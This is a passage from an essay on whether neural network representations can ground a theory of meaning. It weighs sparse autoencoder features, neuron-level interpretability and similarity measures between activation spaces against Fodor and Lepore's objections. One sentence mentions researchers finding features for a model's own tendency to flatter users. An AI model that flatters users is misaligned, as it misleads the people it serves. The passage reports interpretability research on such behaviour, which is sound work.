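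A quick argument for this view is that the autoencoder rebuilds the vector for "king" by adding features together, so those features must be its parts. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips, many strips will be identical, and we can rebuild many words by recombining them. Words that share a strip have something in common, but it depends on the font and page layout, not on what the words mean. Similarly, an autoencoder could find features that help rebuild vectors but are not parts of meanings.

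The analogy refutes the quick argument, but features have two advantages over strips of paper. People can describe many features, but nobody could write a useful description of the words that share a strip. Also, swapping strips can change "cat" into "cot", but the same swap has no consistent effect on the meanings of other words, whereas steering with the Golden Gate feature turned all sorts of conversations towards the bridge. The labels and the steering are therefore some evidence that features are semantic, but the accuracy of the reconstruction is not.

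Grindrod then looks at actual features. Near the start of *Moby-Dick*, the narrator speaks of "growing grim about the mouth". In a dictionary that Anthropic published in 2023 for a very small language model, four features contribute noticeably to the vector for "growing":

| What the feature responds to | Strength, as a percentage of its maximum |
|---|---|
| "Grow" and "grown" | 45 |
| Words that make "me", "myself" or "I" likely | 15 |
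| Words ending in "-ing" | 12 |
| Verbs about the body | 8 |

Grindrod chose this example because it is unusually clear, and all four features fit the sentence. But the first feature, the one for "grow", captures most of the meaning of "growing", and citing it hardly analyses that meaning. Using such a feature comes close to giving every concept its own dimension. The other three features describe the word's grammar and surroundings more than what growing is.

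Features from a larger model look no more like basic meanings. Grindrod sampled 25 features from five layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They included features for references to salt, roofs, air-conditioning systems, video compression standards, pilots' credentials and the keyword "namespace" in computer code. Other researchers have found features for properties of the model's own behaviour, such as flattering the user. The number of features is also a problem. Anthropic's 2023 dictionary had 4,096 features, and its largest in 2024 had 34 million, far more than the number of words in English. With so many features, an autoencoder can work without a small stock of meanings from which to build the rest.

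A sample of 25 features can't rule out basic meanings among the millions of others. A defender could also say that a language model has to represent spelling, grammar, topic and style in the same vector, so we should expect a mixture of features. But then someone has to pick out the features that make up a word's meaning, because the autoencoder's training doesn't.

### What is left of "red"

Fodor would have had reasons to reject the feature composition view, which resembles a theory that he and Jerrold Katz proposed in 1963 and he later gave up. One of them is the residuum problem. Everything red is coloured, so COLOURED seems to be part of the meaning of "red". Removing it should leave whatever separates red from other colours. Removing "unmarried" from "bachelor" leaves "man", which is a possible meaning. But nothing could have the remainder of "red" without already being coloured. The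 remainder is either no meaning at all or simply red, in which case COLOURED was redundant.

Vectors make it easy to subtract colour from "red". Suppose that the direction for colour is (1, 0), "red" is at (1, 1) and "blue" is at (1, −1). The subtraction leaves (0, 1), which is a point in the space, but this doesn't show that it has a meaning. We could treat it as a record of how red differs from blue that never occurs without the colour direction. That seems a sensible way for a network to store the information. If so, some parts of a meaning are not themselves meanings, and we could not understand "red" by first understanding each of its parts.

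Grindrod adds that features come in degrees. We can halve the strength of the royal feature in "king", for example, but it is hard to say what the result would mean, since being a king doesn't come in degrees. He doesn't endorse a solution, but he thinks degrees might help with another of Fodor's complaints, that philosophers have found very few successful definitions. They may have failed because they asked whether one meaning was part of another, rather than to what degree.

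A practical version of the residuum problem arises in sparse autoencoders. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how a small dictionary may have one feature for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. The direction for commas already contains whatever commas share with other punctuation, so a separate punctuation feature would be redundant in the same way as COLOURED. It would increase the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training tends to remove it.

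Sometimes the general feature survives but no longer responds to some of the cases it should cover, a fault known as feature absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues used a dictionary of 300 features and found one that responded to "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", because a new feature responded to that name instead. "Female words other than 'Lily'" is an efficient category for the autoencoder, but it is not a plausible basic meaning.

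Bussmann and colleagues' remedy is to train several dictionaries, each nested inside the next. On Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 features had to rebuild the activation vectors by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The early features had to be general because they had to work without the later ones. To measure absorption, they tested features that should respond to every word beginning with a particular letter. The absorption rate fell from 0.49 with a standard design to 0.05, while the share of variation that the reconstruction captured fell only from 72 to 70 per cent.

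They conclude that the faults come from a short-sighted training objective and are not inherent in sparse autoencoders, and their results on absorption support this. But those results concern a word's first letter rather than its meaning, and the researchers still chose the sizes of the nested dictionaries. When Grindrod sampled 25 features from another set of matryoshka dictionaries, the general ones included forms of the verb "to be" and mathematical notation, and the specific ones included hospital stays and the word "the".

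### Is there one right dictionary?

The blue square from the earlier example shows why dictionaries of different sizes contain different features. Its activation vector is (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with separate features for blue and square can rebuild this vector using both at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. If the dictionary has room for another feature that points straight at (0.5, 0.87), it can rebuild the vector using that feature alone at strength 1, which halves the penalty on total strength. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the lower penalty pushes training towards a single feature for blue squares rather than separate features for blue things and squares.

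Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, while a large one might have nine, one for each combination. This affects which things look alike:

| | Features in common, small dictionary | Features in common, large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square and blue circle | 1 (blue) | 0 |
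| Blue square and red circle | 0 | 0 |

In the large dictionary, a blue square shares no more features with a blue circle than with a red circle, even though the network and its activation vectors are unchanged. This closely resembles Fodor and Lepore's example of nose width and weight. It is a problem for the feature composition view, which identifies meanings with lists of features, but not for a theory like Churchland's that relies on the distances between activation vectors, because those distances stay the same.

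Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of parts that cannot be divided further. To test completeness, they moved features one at a time from a dictionary of 1,536 into one of 768 and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Adding these tended to improve the reconstruction, which means they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, the larger dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller one had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it.

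Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their features can often be broken down into others. Leask and colleagues showed this by training another sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary, as if those directions were activation vectors. The new autoencoder rebuilt each direction from about four of its own features. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of the parts, it picked the right original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

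However, the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions. Many famous German-speaking scientists worked on electricity, so much of what makes the feature specific to Einstein may be in the other 45 per cent. This is the residuum problem again, and it counts against treating the Einstein feature as just the sum of the listed parts. Leask and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, which is why Grindrod does not rely on their conclusion.

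They recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. Nested training doesn't remove the need to choose because, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes, it doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. Fodor and Lepore wanted to know what makes one choice of dimensions correct, and usefulness doesn't settle that. The best dictionary for removing dangerous knowledge from a model may differ from the best one for explaining its answers, but the meaning of "king" presumably doesn't depend on the researcher's task.

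Leading research teams have become less interested in decomposing models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately useful problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour in models already in use, and are not evidence that no correct decomposition exists.

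### Circles, surfaces and the space between features

Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful items of the same kind as words, rather than the building blocks of word meanings. Features with similar meanings tend to have similar directions, just as words do, so he proposes adding them to the holist's network of neighbours. A feature for royalty would then be one more node alongside "king" and "queen". An autoencoder's dictionary looks atomistic, he says, because it lists each feature under its own label without stating how it relates to the others.

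He sees a difficulty with this, because a network consists of separate nodes, whereas directions are continuous. Between any two directions there is a third, and if all of them were features, the network would need infinitely many nodes. He answers that most of the directions in between have no meaning. We shouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air-conditioning systems, or between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall. He allows that some meanings, such as how tall a person must be to count as "tall", may be continuous.

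Recent work suggests that continuous cases are common. The standard example is the days of the week. In 2024, researchers reported that language models represent them in a circle. A straight line from Monday to Sunday would put those two days furthest apart, even though Monday follows Sunday. On a circle of radius 1 with the seven days equally spaced, neighbouring days, including Sunday and Monday, are 0.87 apart, while Monday and Thursday are 1.95 apart. Researchers still dispute the exact shape, and *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) argues for a different arrangement in three models.

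Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for days, ages, temperatures and colours in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it. They averaged the activation vectors for each value, much as Churchland's prototypes are averages, then moved the model's activity gradually from one average to another. Between Wednesday and Thursday, for instance, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so the points in between affected the output in a sensible way. It is easy to say what the points between colours might mean, since orange lies between red and yellow.

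Sparse autoencoders break such surfaces into pieces. Ideally, a few features would span the whole circle of weekdays and be active together for every day. Bhalla and colleagues found that an autoencoder often uses many features instead, each covering a short stretch, with some stretches covered by several features. Two training runs may therefore divide the same circle differently and be equally accurate. This explains some of the disagreement between dictionaries without implying that the model has no definite structure. Steering with one of these features can also go wrong, because moving the activation vector in a straight line may take it off the curve.

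Other shapes suit other subjects:

- *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a model keeps track of the length of a line so that it knows where to break it. The character counts lie along a rippling curve, which keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without using a dimension for each.
- *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) found that the positions of stars and constellations lie on a sphere.
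- *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) recovered an arrangement of cities that matched their latitudes and longitudes.
- *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compares several candidate shapes for numbers. A circle that repeats every ten puts 7 and 17 in the same place, while a helix keeps them apart and still brings out their shared last digit.

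These findings fit Churchland's theory better than a dictionary does. The distances between the weekdays capture their order, and rotating the axes does not change those distances, just as it did not for the four photographs. Neither axis therefore has to represent anything.

A version of the question about choosing dimensions remains. Researchers usually choose a subject in advance, such as weekdays, write sentences that differ only in the day, and look for the directions along which the activation vectors vary. They have therefore decided how things are to be similar before they measure anything. Bhalla and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require this choice. It groups features that tend to be active at the same time or to exclude one another, then examines the surface that each group covers. On artificial data it recovered the shapes that the researchers had put in, and in a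 language model it found both familiar shapes and new ones. They consider it unreliable when features respond to a mixture of things, but call it the best option until better tools exist.

### Back to single neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought individual units were unreadable. In 2026 several groups challenged this view for the hidden units, or neurons, in the step after self-attention in each transformer layer. When one of these neurons is active, it adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the vector for the current word. Each neuron therefore has a direction that the model itself learned. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons give as sparse a description of a model's activity as autoencoder features do.

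Cammarata, who helped to introduce the idea of superposition, now thinks it was mostly a misreading. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he re-examines an image network in which a car feature had seemed to be spread across dog neurons for later units to recover. He finds that no later unit reads that combination. He estimates that, when positive and negative activity are counted separately, about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a recent language model, have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of one original job. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

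His colleagues at the company Goodfire reach a similar view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), summarising their work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, reports that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons worked about as well in steering tests as directions that researchers had trained for steering.

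These results weaken Churchland's 1996 reply, which relied on the claim that hidden units normally detect nothing anyone can name. They also provide the best available answer to Fodor and Lepore's question about how to choose dimensions. A model computes with its neurons, so researchers describing it don't have to decide how many there should be or how heavily to penalise their activity. They do have to make those choices for a dictionary, which is one of many possible descriptions of the model.

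Deciding what a neuron stands for is harder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. One of their examples is a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has one function if its function is to produce the name, but at least two unrelated functions if it represents what the name refers to. Cammarata accepts that his percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how much weak activity is included.

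Neurons also represent broader or narrower categories depending on the size of the network. When Cammarata trained image networks of very different sizes, a small network might have one neuron for cars where a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Each network is most naturally described in terms of its own neurons, but the two sets of neurons differ in number, and the small network's car neuron has no single counterpart in the large one.

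## Comparing activation spaces that have different dimensions

Fodor and Lepore thought that a mismatch in dimensions defeats any theory that measures similarity of meaning by distance. In their Nebraska example, the person who has never heard of Guadalajara has no value for closeness to Guadalajara, so we can't subtract one value from another on that dimension, as the distance formula requires.

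Filling in a zero for a missing dimension worked for word counts, but it won't work for closeness to Guadalajara. A zero would mean that Nebraska is as far from Guadalajara as a place can be, and someone who has never heard of Guadalajara doesn't believe that. We could leave the dimension out instead, but Fodor and Lepore doubt that anyone can say which dimensions to leave out without relying on the analytic/synthetic distinction.

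Two people can also share every dimension and give the dimensions different weights. In Fodor and Lepore's example, both people judge philosophers and engineers partly by how well read they are. One thinks this is important for philosophers and hardly matters for engineers, and the other thinks the reverse. We can add a weight w for each dimension to the distance formula:

d = √(w₁ × difference₁² + w₂ × difference₂²)

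Suppose that both people place philosophers at (8, 4) and engineers at (4, 7), where the first number stands for reading and the second for mathematics. The differences are 4 and 3. Mathematics always has a weight of 1, so the distance is √(16 + 9) = 5 if reading has a weight of 1, and 3 if reading has a weight of 0. One person gives reading a weight of 1 when she applies her standards for philosophers and 0 when she applies those for engineers, so she gets a distance of 5 by the first and 3 by the second. The other person's weights for reading are reversed, so she gets 3 and 5. They agree about all the coordinates, but neither has a single distance that we can compare with the other's.

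### Comparing distances instead of coordinates

Laakso and Cottrell compare distances within each space, so they never have to subtract a coordinate in one space from a coordinate in another. They give two networks the same set of inputs and record the activation vector that each input produces. For each network, they list the Euclidean distance between every pair of vectors. With m inputs, each list has m(m − 1)/2 distances, however many units the network has. They then calculate the correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 1 means that the distances in the two lists rise and fall exactly in step, 0 means that there is no such relationship, and −1 means that the distances in one list rise exactly as those in the other fall.

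Here is an example with three inputs, a network with two hidden units and a network with three:

| | Two units | Three units |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Pear | (3, 0) | (1, 2, 5) |
| Brick | (0, 4) | (2.67, 1.33, 0.33) |

The distances in the first network are:

- apple to pear: √(3² + 0²) = 3
- apple to brick: √(0² + 4²) = 4
- pear to brick: √(3² + 4²) = 5

In the second network they are:

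- apple to pear: √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3
- apple to brick: √(2.67² + 1.33² + 2.67²) ≈ 4
- pear to brick: √(1.67² + 0.67² + 4.67²) ≈ 5

Both lists are 3, 4, 5, so the correlation is 1. The three points form the same triangle in both networks, although in the second it lies on a plane tilted relative to all three axes. Every unit's activity in the second network differs between any two of the inputs, so we couldn't have found the match by pairing units or by deleting one.

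Fodor and Lepore seem to have missed this. They describe Churchland's proposal as fitting a smaller space into a larger one "so long as the dimensions of my space are a subset" of yours. But in the passage they quote, Churchland allows the shared shape to lie on a plane "of some orientation or other", as it does here. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, traces the mistake to the assumption that each hidden unit is a semantic dimension. On that assumption, an extra unit must add to the content, as "wet, drinkable and H₂O" adds to "wet and drinkable". If content depends only on how the points are arranged, an extra unit need not add anything.

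The method also works in the Nebraska case. Suppose one person's concepts of Nebraska, Iowa and Texas are at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). Another person has the same coordinates plus a third for closeness to Guadalajara, which is 0 for Nebraska and Iowa and 3 for Texas. The distances for Nebraska–Iowa, Nebraska–Texas and Iowa–Texas are 3, 4 and 5 for the first person and 3, 5 and 5.8 for the second, and the correlation between the two sets is 0.97. Similarity between spaces with different dimensions is therefore defined, and Fodor and Lepore's question of how much difference we can tolerate becomes one of degree.

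But 0.97 describes the two sets of concepts as a whole, while Fodor and Lepore had asked about one concept, NEBRASKA. We could compare just the distances from Nebraska (3 and 4 for one person, 3 and 5 for the other), but a concept's score would then depend on which others we included. We could include Guadalajara only if the first person had some concept of it. The method works only with things that both people can respond to, so it can't compare concepts that only one of them has.

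### The colour experiments

Laakso and Cottrell tested their method on networks that sorted colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Their data were measurements of how strongly each of 627 samples reflected light at 61 wavelengths. For the first experiment they kept 12 of the 61 readings and presented them to the networks in four ways, which they compared to the senses of different species:

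- The "real" encoding used 12 input units, one for each reading, with values between 0 and 1.
- The "binary" encoding wrote each reading as an eight-digit binary number, which took 96 input units.
- The "gaussian" encoding spread each reading over five units, with the most activity in the units closest to its value.
- The "sequential" encoding ignored the light. It numbered the samples from 001 to 627 and gave each digit its own unit, so sample 345 became (0.3, 0.4, 0.5).

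The sequential encoding was usable only because the samples were ordered by colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on. It was still awkward, because neighbouring samples could have codes that were far apart, such as (0.4, 0.5, 0.9) for sample 459 and (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) for sample 460.

For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units and different random starting weights. They compared the networks' hidden layers by correlating 196,251 distances from each. The correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding. Between networks with different encodings, they were above 0.8 for the real, binary and gaussian encodings and somewhat lower when one of the networks used the sequential encoding.

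These three "species" were less different than they sound. Laakso and Cottrell had expected the encodings to differ in which samples were similar, but the correlation between the real and gaussian inputs was nearly 1 before any training, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with each of them. Only the sequential inputs were almost unrelated to the rest, so they are the best test of whether creatures with different senses can arrive at the same arrangement.

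The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. It used the real encoding, now with all 61 readings, and a variant of the sequential encoding. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. For the others, the average correlations were:

| | Real | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with different numbers of hidden units (3 to 10) | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| Ten networks with five hidden units and different starting weights | 0.929 | 0.944 |
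| Hidden layers and their own inputs | 0.232 | 0.333 |

So the number of hidden units made almost no difference, as long as there were enough of them. The low correlations in the last row also show that the hidden layers had not simply copied the arrangement of their inputs.

But the correlation was only about 0.3 between networks trained on the real encoding and networks trained on the sequential one. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training. That may be part of the reason, but the networks had trained for long enough to agree closely with others that used the same encoding. Each encoding seems to have led to its own arrangement. In Churchland's defence, a catalogue number is not much like a sense, and no animal has to learn colours from one. Still, the experiments support his view much better for differences in the number of neurons than for differences in the senses.

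In *Representation in Neural Networks*, Townsend (2023) repeated all the experiments from Laakso and Cottrell's longer 2000 paper and got similar results.

Churchland's 1998 paper centres on Laakso and Cottrell's measurements. He imagined two networks that sort faces into four families, the Hatfields, Andersons, Wilsons and McCoys. Each network has a prototype for each family, and lines between the four prototypes form the edges of a solid. If the two solids have the same shape, Churchland counts the networks as having the same concepts, even if the solids have different positions and orientations in their activation spaces. He added that we need not know in advance which corners correspond, since an irregular solid normally fits another in only one way. He called Laakso and Cottrell's work "a decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore, who replied that he had at best shown how to compare brain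 states, not how to compare what those states mean.

### What a high correlation can hide

Churchland also proposed a formula of his own, which Townsend sets out. For each edge, it divides the difference between the two networks' lengths by their sum:

similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′)

AB is the distance between two prototypes in one network, and A′B′ is the corresponding distance in the other. The formula and the correlation can disagree, as we can see by comparing two other triangles with the one whose sides are 3, 4 and 5:

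| Sides of the other triangle | Correlation | Churchland's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 10 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 13, 14, 15 | 1 | 0.44 |

A triangle with sides 6, 8 and 10 has the same shape as one with sides 3, 4 and 5 but is twice as large, so Churchland's formula lowers the score for a difference in size alone. Laakso and Cottrell chose correlation partly to avoid this. But correlation is also unaffected by adding a constant to all the distances. Adding 10 to each side of the 3, 4, 5 triangle gives a 13, 14, 15 triangle, which has no right angle and is much closer to equilateral, yet the correlation between the two is perfect. Dividing each distance by the total for its own network before using Churchland's formula gives 1 for the 6, 8, 10 triangle and 0.94 for the 13, 14, 15 triangle, which seems about right. Townsend compared the two original methods on various arrangements and preferred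 correlation because he found it more sensitive to the relevant structure.

A more serious problem arises when the inputs fall into categories. Suppose that two networks each sort six pictures into categories A, B and C, with two pictures in each, and produce these distances:

| Pairs of pictures | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Same category (3 pairs) | 1 | 1 |
| One from A, one from B (4 pairs) | 8 | 12 |
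| One from A, one from C (4 pairs) | 10 | 10 |
| One from B, one from C (4 pairs) | 12 | 8 |

The networks arrange the categories in opposite ways. In the first, B is closer to A than to C, and in the second it is closer to C. The correlation is −1 if we compare only the three prototypes, but it is 0.72 over all 15 pairs, because both networks put pictures from the same category close together. Any two networks that have learned to sort the pictures are likely to do that.

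This could explain some of the agreement in the colour experiments, where every network learned the same five labels. But it can't explain all of the agreement among the networks with three hidden units. Five points can't all be the same distance apart in three dimensions, so those networks had to put some colours closer together than others.

Townsend measured the effect in networks that identify people from photographs. He trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units on pictures of ten people, each showing eight expressions. The average correlation between networks was 0.94 across all the pictures, 0.81 for the ten prototypes alone, and 0.66 for the pictures of each person. Laakso and Cottrell's method produces the first score, which makes the networks look most similar. But Churchland's theory depends on the other two, because it holds that the distances between prototypes reflect how the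 categories are related and the distances within a category reflect how typical each member is.

Townsend concludes that face networks can differ in how they arrange people relative to one another, and that these arrangements may have little to do with which faces humans find alike. Colour networks, by contrast, developed consistent arrangements that matched human judgements of colour across a wide range of colour tasks. This is plausibly because colours have an order that helps with the task, whereas a network can name ten people without representing which of them look alike.

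### Matching concepts without labels

All of these comparisons pair the points by their inputs, so the vector for a red sample in one network is matched with the vector for the same sample in the other. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, asked whether the distances alone could reveal which points belong together. They were answering Fodor, who had argued that two people's concepts of George Washington can be similar only if some of their beliefs about him are identical. Their algorithm, ABSURDIST, is given no information about anyone's beliefs, only a table of the distances between each person's unlabeled concepts.

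Goldstone and Rogosky imagine two people, Joan and John, who both have a concept of a mushroom, although John thinks that mushrooms grow from seeds and Joan knows that they grow from spores. Goldstone and Rogosky's algorithm assigns a strength between 0 and 1 to every possible pairing of one of Joan's concepts with one of John's. The strengths start near 0.5, and the algorithm adjusts them all together, thousands of times. A pairing becomes stronger if its two concepts are at similar distances from other concepts that already seem to correspond, and weaker if either concept has a strong pairing with another concept.

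For example, suppose Joan's MUSHROOM is a distance of 7 from her FUNGUS, and one of John's concepts, X, is 7.5 from another, Y. The algorithm converts the difference of 0.5 into a similarity of e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, and multiplies this by the current strength of the pairing between FUNGUS and Y. If that strength is 0.5, the result is about 0.3, which the algorithm adds to the support for pairing MUSHROOM with X. It then divides the total support by the number of other concepts. The support for pairing MUSHROOM with X increases as the pairing between FUNGUS and Y gets stronger.

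To test the algorithm, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random over a square, copied them, and moved each copy slightly. With random shifts of 0.3 per cent, the algorithm matched every point correctly in fewer than half of the runs with three points, 74 per cent of those with five, and 92 per cent of those with fifteen. Adding points allows more mismatches, but it also gives each point a more distinctive set of distances to the others. The results support the holist's idea that a rich enough system of relations can determine the place of each item in it.

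The algorithm could also find a group of three points among seven. When each person had a concept that the other lacked, such as TRUFFLE for Joan and MOREL for John, it paired the three shared concepts and left the others unmatched. Guadalajara could also be left unmatched.

However, the shifts were tiny. If the percentages refer to the width of the square, 0.3 per cent is 3 units in 1,000. With shifts of 0.6 per cent, the algorithm matched all fifteen points in only 17 per cent of runs. This is far better than guessing, which would succeed less than once in a trillion attempts, but people's concepts presumably differ by much more than half a per cent. The similarity formula may partly explain the low success rate, because it treats two distances that differ by 3 as only 5 per cent similar. It also compares raw distances, so unlike a correlation, it would need adjusting if all of John's distances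 were twice Joan's.

The algorithm did much better with a little outside help. With fifteen points and shifts of 0.6 per cent, it paired 31 per cent of the points correctly on its own. Goldstone and Rogosky then started one correct pairing at full strength, as if Joan and John had used the same word or pointed at the same thing. Improving that pairing alone could have raised the figure to 35.6 per cent at most, but the figure rose far more, because each correct pairing supports others. They conclude that a concept's relations to other concepts and its connections with the outside world make each other more useful rather than competing.

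Goldstone and Rogosky also think that Fodor was wrong to require identical concepts. John's ALLIGATOR may be similar to Joan's CROCODILE, but the two do not correspond, because his CROCODILE is a better match for hers. Correspondence is therefore stricter than similarity but less strict than identity, and it lets us say that John knows less about mushrooms than Joan does. But we cannot learn from the distances what any of the concepts is about, and Goldstone and Rogosky say that their algorithm is not a complete account of meaning.

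### From networks to brains

In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced representational similarity analysis, which applies much the same idea as Laakso and Cottrell's to brains. Researchers show a person or an animal a set of pictures, record the pattern of activity for each, and make a table of the differences between each pair of patterns. They can correlate this table with one from another brain, from an artificial network, or from people's judgements of which pictures are alike. In another study that year, Kriegeskorte and his colleagues used 92 pictures to compare people in a brain scanner with monkeys that had electrodes in a similar visual area. They couldn't match individual measurements between the two species, because the scanner measures blood flow and the electrodes measure the firing of single cells. But the two tables, with 4,186 distances each,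 had a correlation of about 0.5, and in both species pictures of living things tended to produce similar patterns.

A high score does not show that two systems respond to the same properties. Suppose we use four pictures in which the larger objects are also brighter, with values of 1, 2, 4 and 7 for both size and brightness. If one system registers only size and the other only brightness, the distances between the pictures are identical in both systems and the correlation is 1. To tell the systems apart, we would need pictures in which size and brightness vary independently. That is easy with two known properties but much harder with photographs, which differ in many ways at once.

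Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistaken inferences of this kind could explain why studies disagree about how closely image networks resemble primate visual systems. The problem also matters for Churchland, because on his theory the same arrangement of points would give the two systems the same concepts. That would be odd if one tracks size and the other tracks brightness. He could appeal to their different causes in the world, which he included in his 1998 account, but then the arrangement alone would not determine which concepts a system has.

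Researchers also disagree about which measure to use. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as "hopelessly replete with competing methods" and calls for agreement on some basic principles. Some methods compare shapes. These include representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment, which is now standard in machine learning. Others measure how well the activity in one system predicts the activity in the other.

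The two approaches can give opposite answers about whether two networks are similar. If one network has the points (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), as before, and the first unit in another network is ten times as active, the second network's points are (0, 0), (30, 0) and (0, 4). We can predict each network's activity perfectly from the other's by multiplying or dividing the first unit's activity by ten, so the networks count as the same by this standard. But the distances in the second network are 30, 4 and 30.3, and their correlation with the first network's distances of 3, 4 and 5 is only 0.01, so the networks look almost unrelated when we compare distances.

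Whether stretching an axis matters depends on what we want to know. It doesn't change what information a layer contains, and other weights can compensate for it, as in word2vec, but it may greatly affect which things the system treats as alike. Churchland's account of similarity depends on distances, so he can't accept the prediction standard without giving up that account. He still has to say which layer's distances matter. Fodor and Lepore's point about weights also applies, since stretching an axis gives one dimension more weight than another.

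To rely less on exact distances, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) propose, in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, comparing the topology of two sets of activity patterns, which is roughly how the points in each set connect with their neighbours. They want a description that distinguishes brain regions with different functions but is not much affected by noise or by the peculiarities of individual brains. Such a description would suit a version of Churchland's theory based on groupings better than one based on solids with edges of definite lengths.

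### Do language models share one geometry?

Interest in these measures grew when researchers began to find similar arrangements in large networks that had been trained very differently. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and his colleagues argued that networks are converging on a single way of representing the world as they become more capable. The name comes from Plato's image of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On their view, pictures and sentences are like different shadows of the same objects, and a network that learned enough from either would come to model the objects themselves.

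Huh and his colleagues measured agreement between two networks by giving both the same items, finding each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network, and calculating the share of neighbours in common. Among 78 image networks, those that could perform more tasks agreed more with one another. They then compared image networks with language models by giving the image networks about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models agreed more with the image networks, although the language models had been trained only on text.

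However, the highest score between pictures and text was about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so fewer than two in ten neighbours were shared. Chance would produce about one in a hundred, so the agreement is real, but it is far from a common geometry. Huh and his colleagues said they did not know whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or a sign of important differences.

The correction that Gröger and colleagues published in 2026 makes the stronger reading of the hypothesis hard to defend, because after it is applied, networks still match in which items are neighbours but no longer in the distances between items. This helps Churchland if having the same concepts means having the same neighbours, since very different networks may then be coming to share concepts. But in 1998 he suggested that it means having solids of the same shape, and on that view the evidence for convergence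 largely disappears.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang, Vitaly Shmatikov and John Morris put a version of the hypothesis to a practical test. They worked with embedding models, which turn a whole passage of text into one vector, and tried to translate vectors from one model's space into another's. Their method, vec2vec, had no pairs of vectors to learn from. Each model had embedded about a million passages, and the two sets of passages did not overlap. The translator had to meet three conditions:

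- A second network, trained to spot translations, should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
- A vector translated into the other space and back again should end up where it started.
- The relations among a group of vectors should be the same before and after translation.

The last condition turns Laakso and Cottrell's measure of similarity into a goal for training.

To check the results, Jha and his colleagues embedded new passages with both models and compared each translated vector with the one the other model produced for the same passage. In the best cases, the average cosine similarity was 0.92. For some pairs of models, the closest real vector was the correct one for every passage in a set of more than 8,000. The translations kept enough detail to reveal some of the contents of private emails and medical records, so someone who stole a database of vectors might be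 able to recover parts of the original texts without knowing which model produced the vectors.

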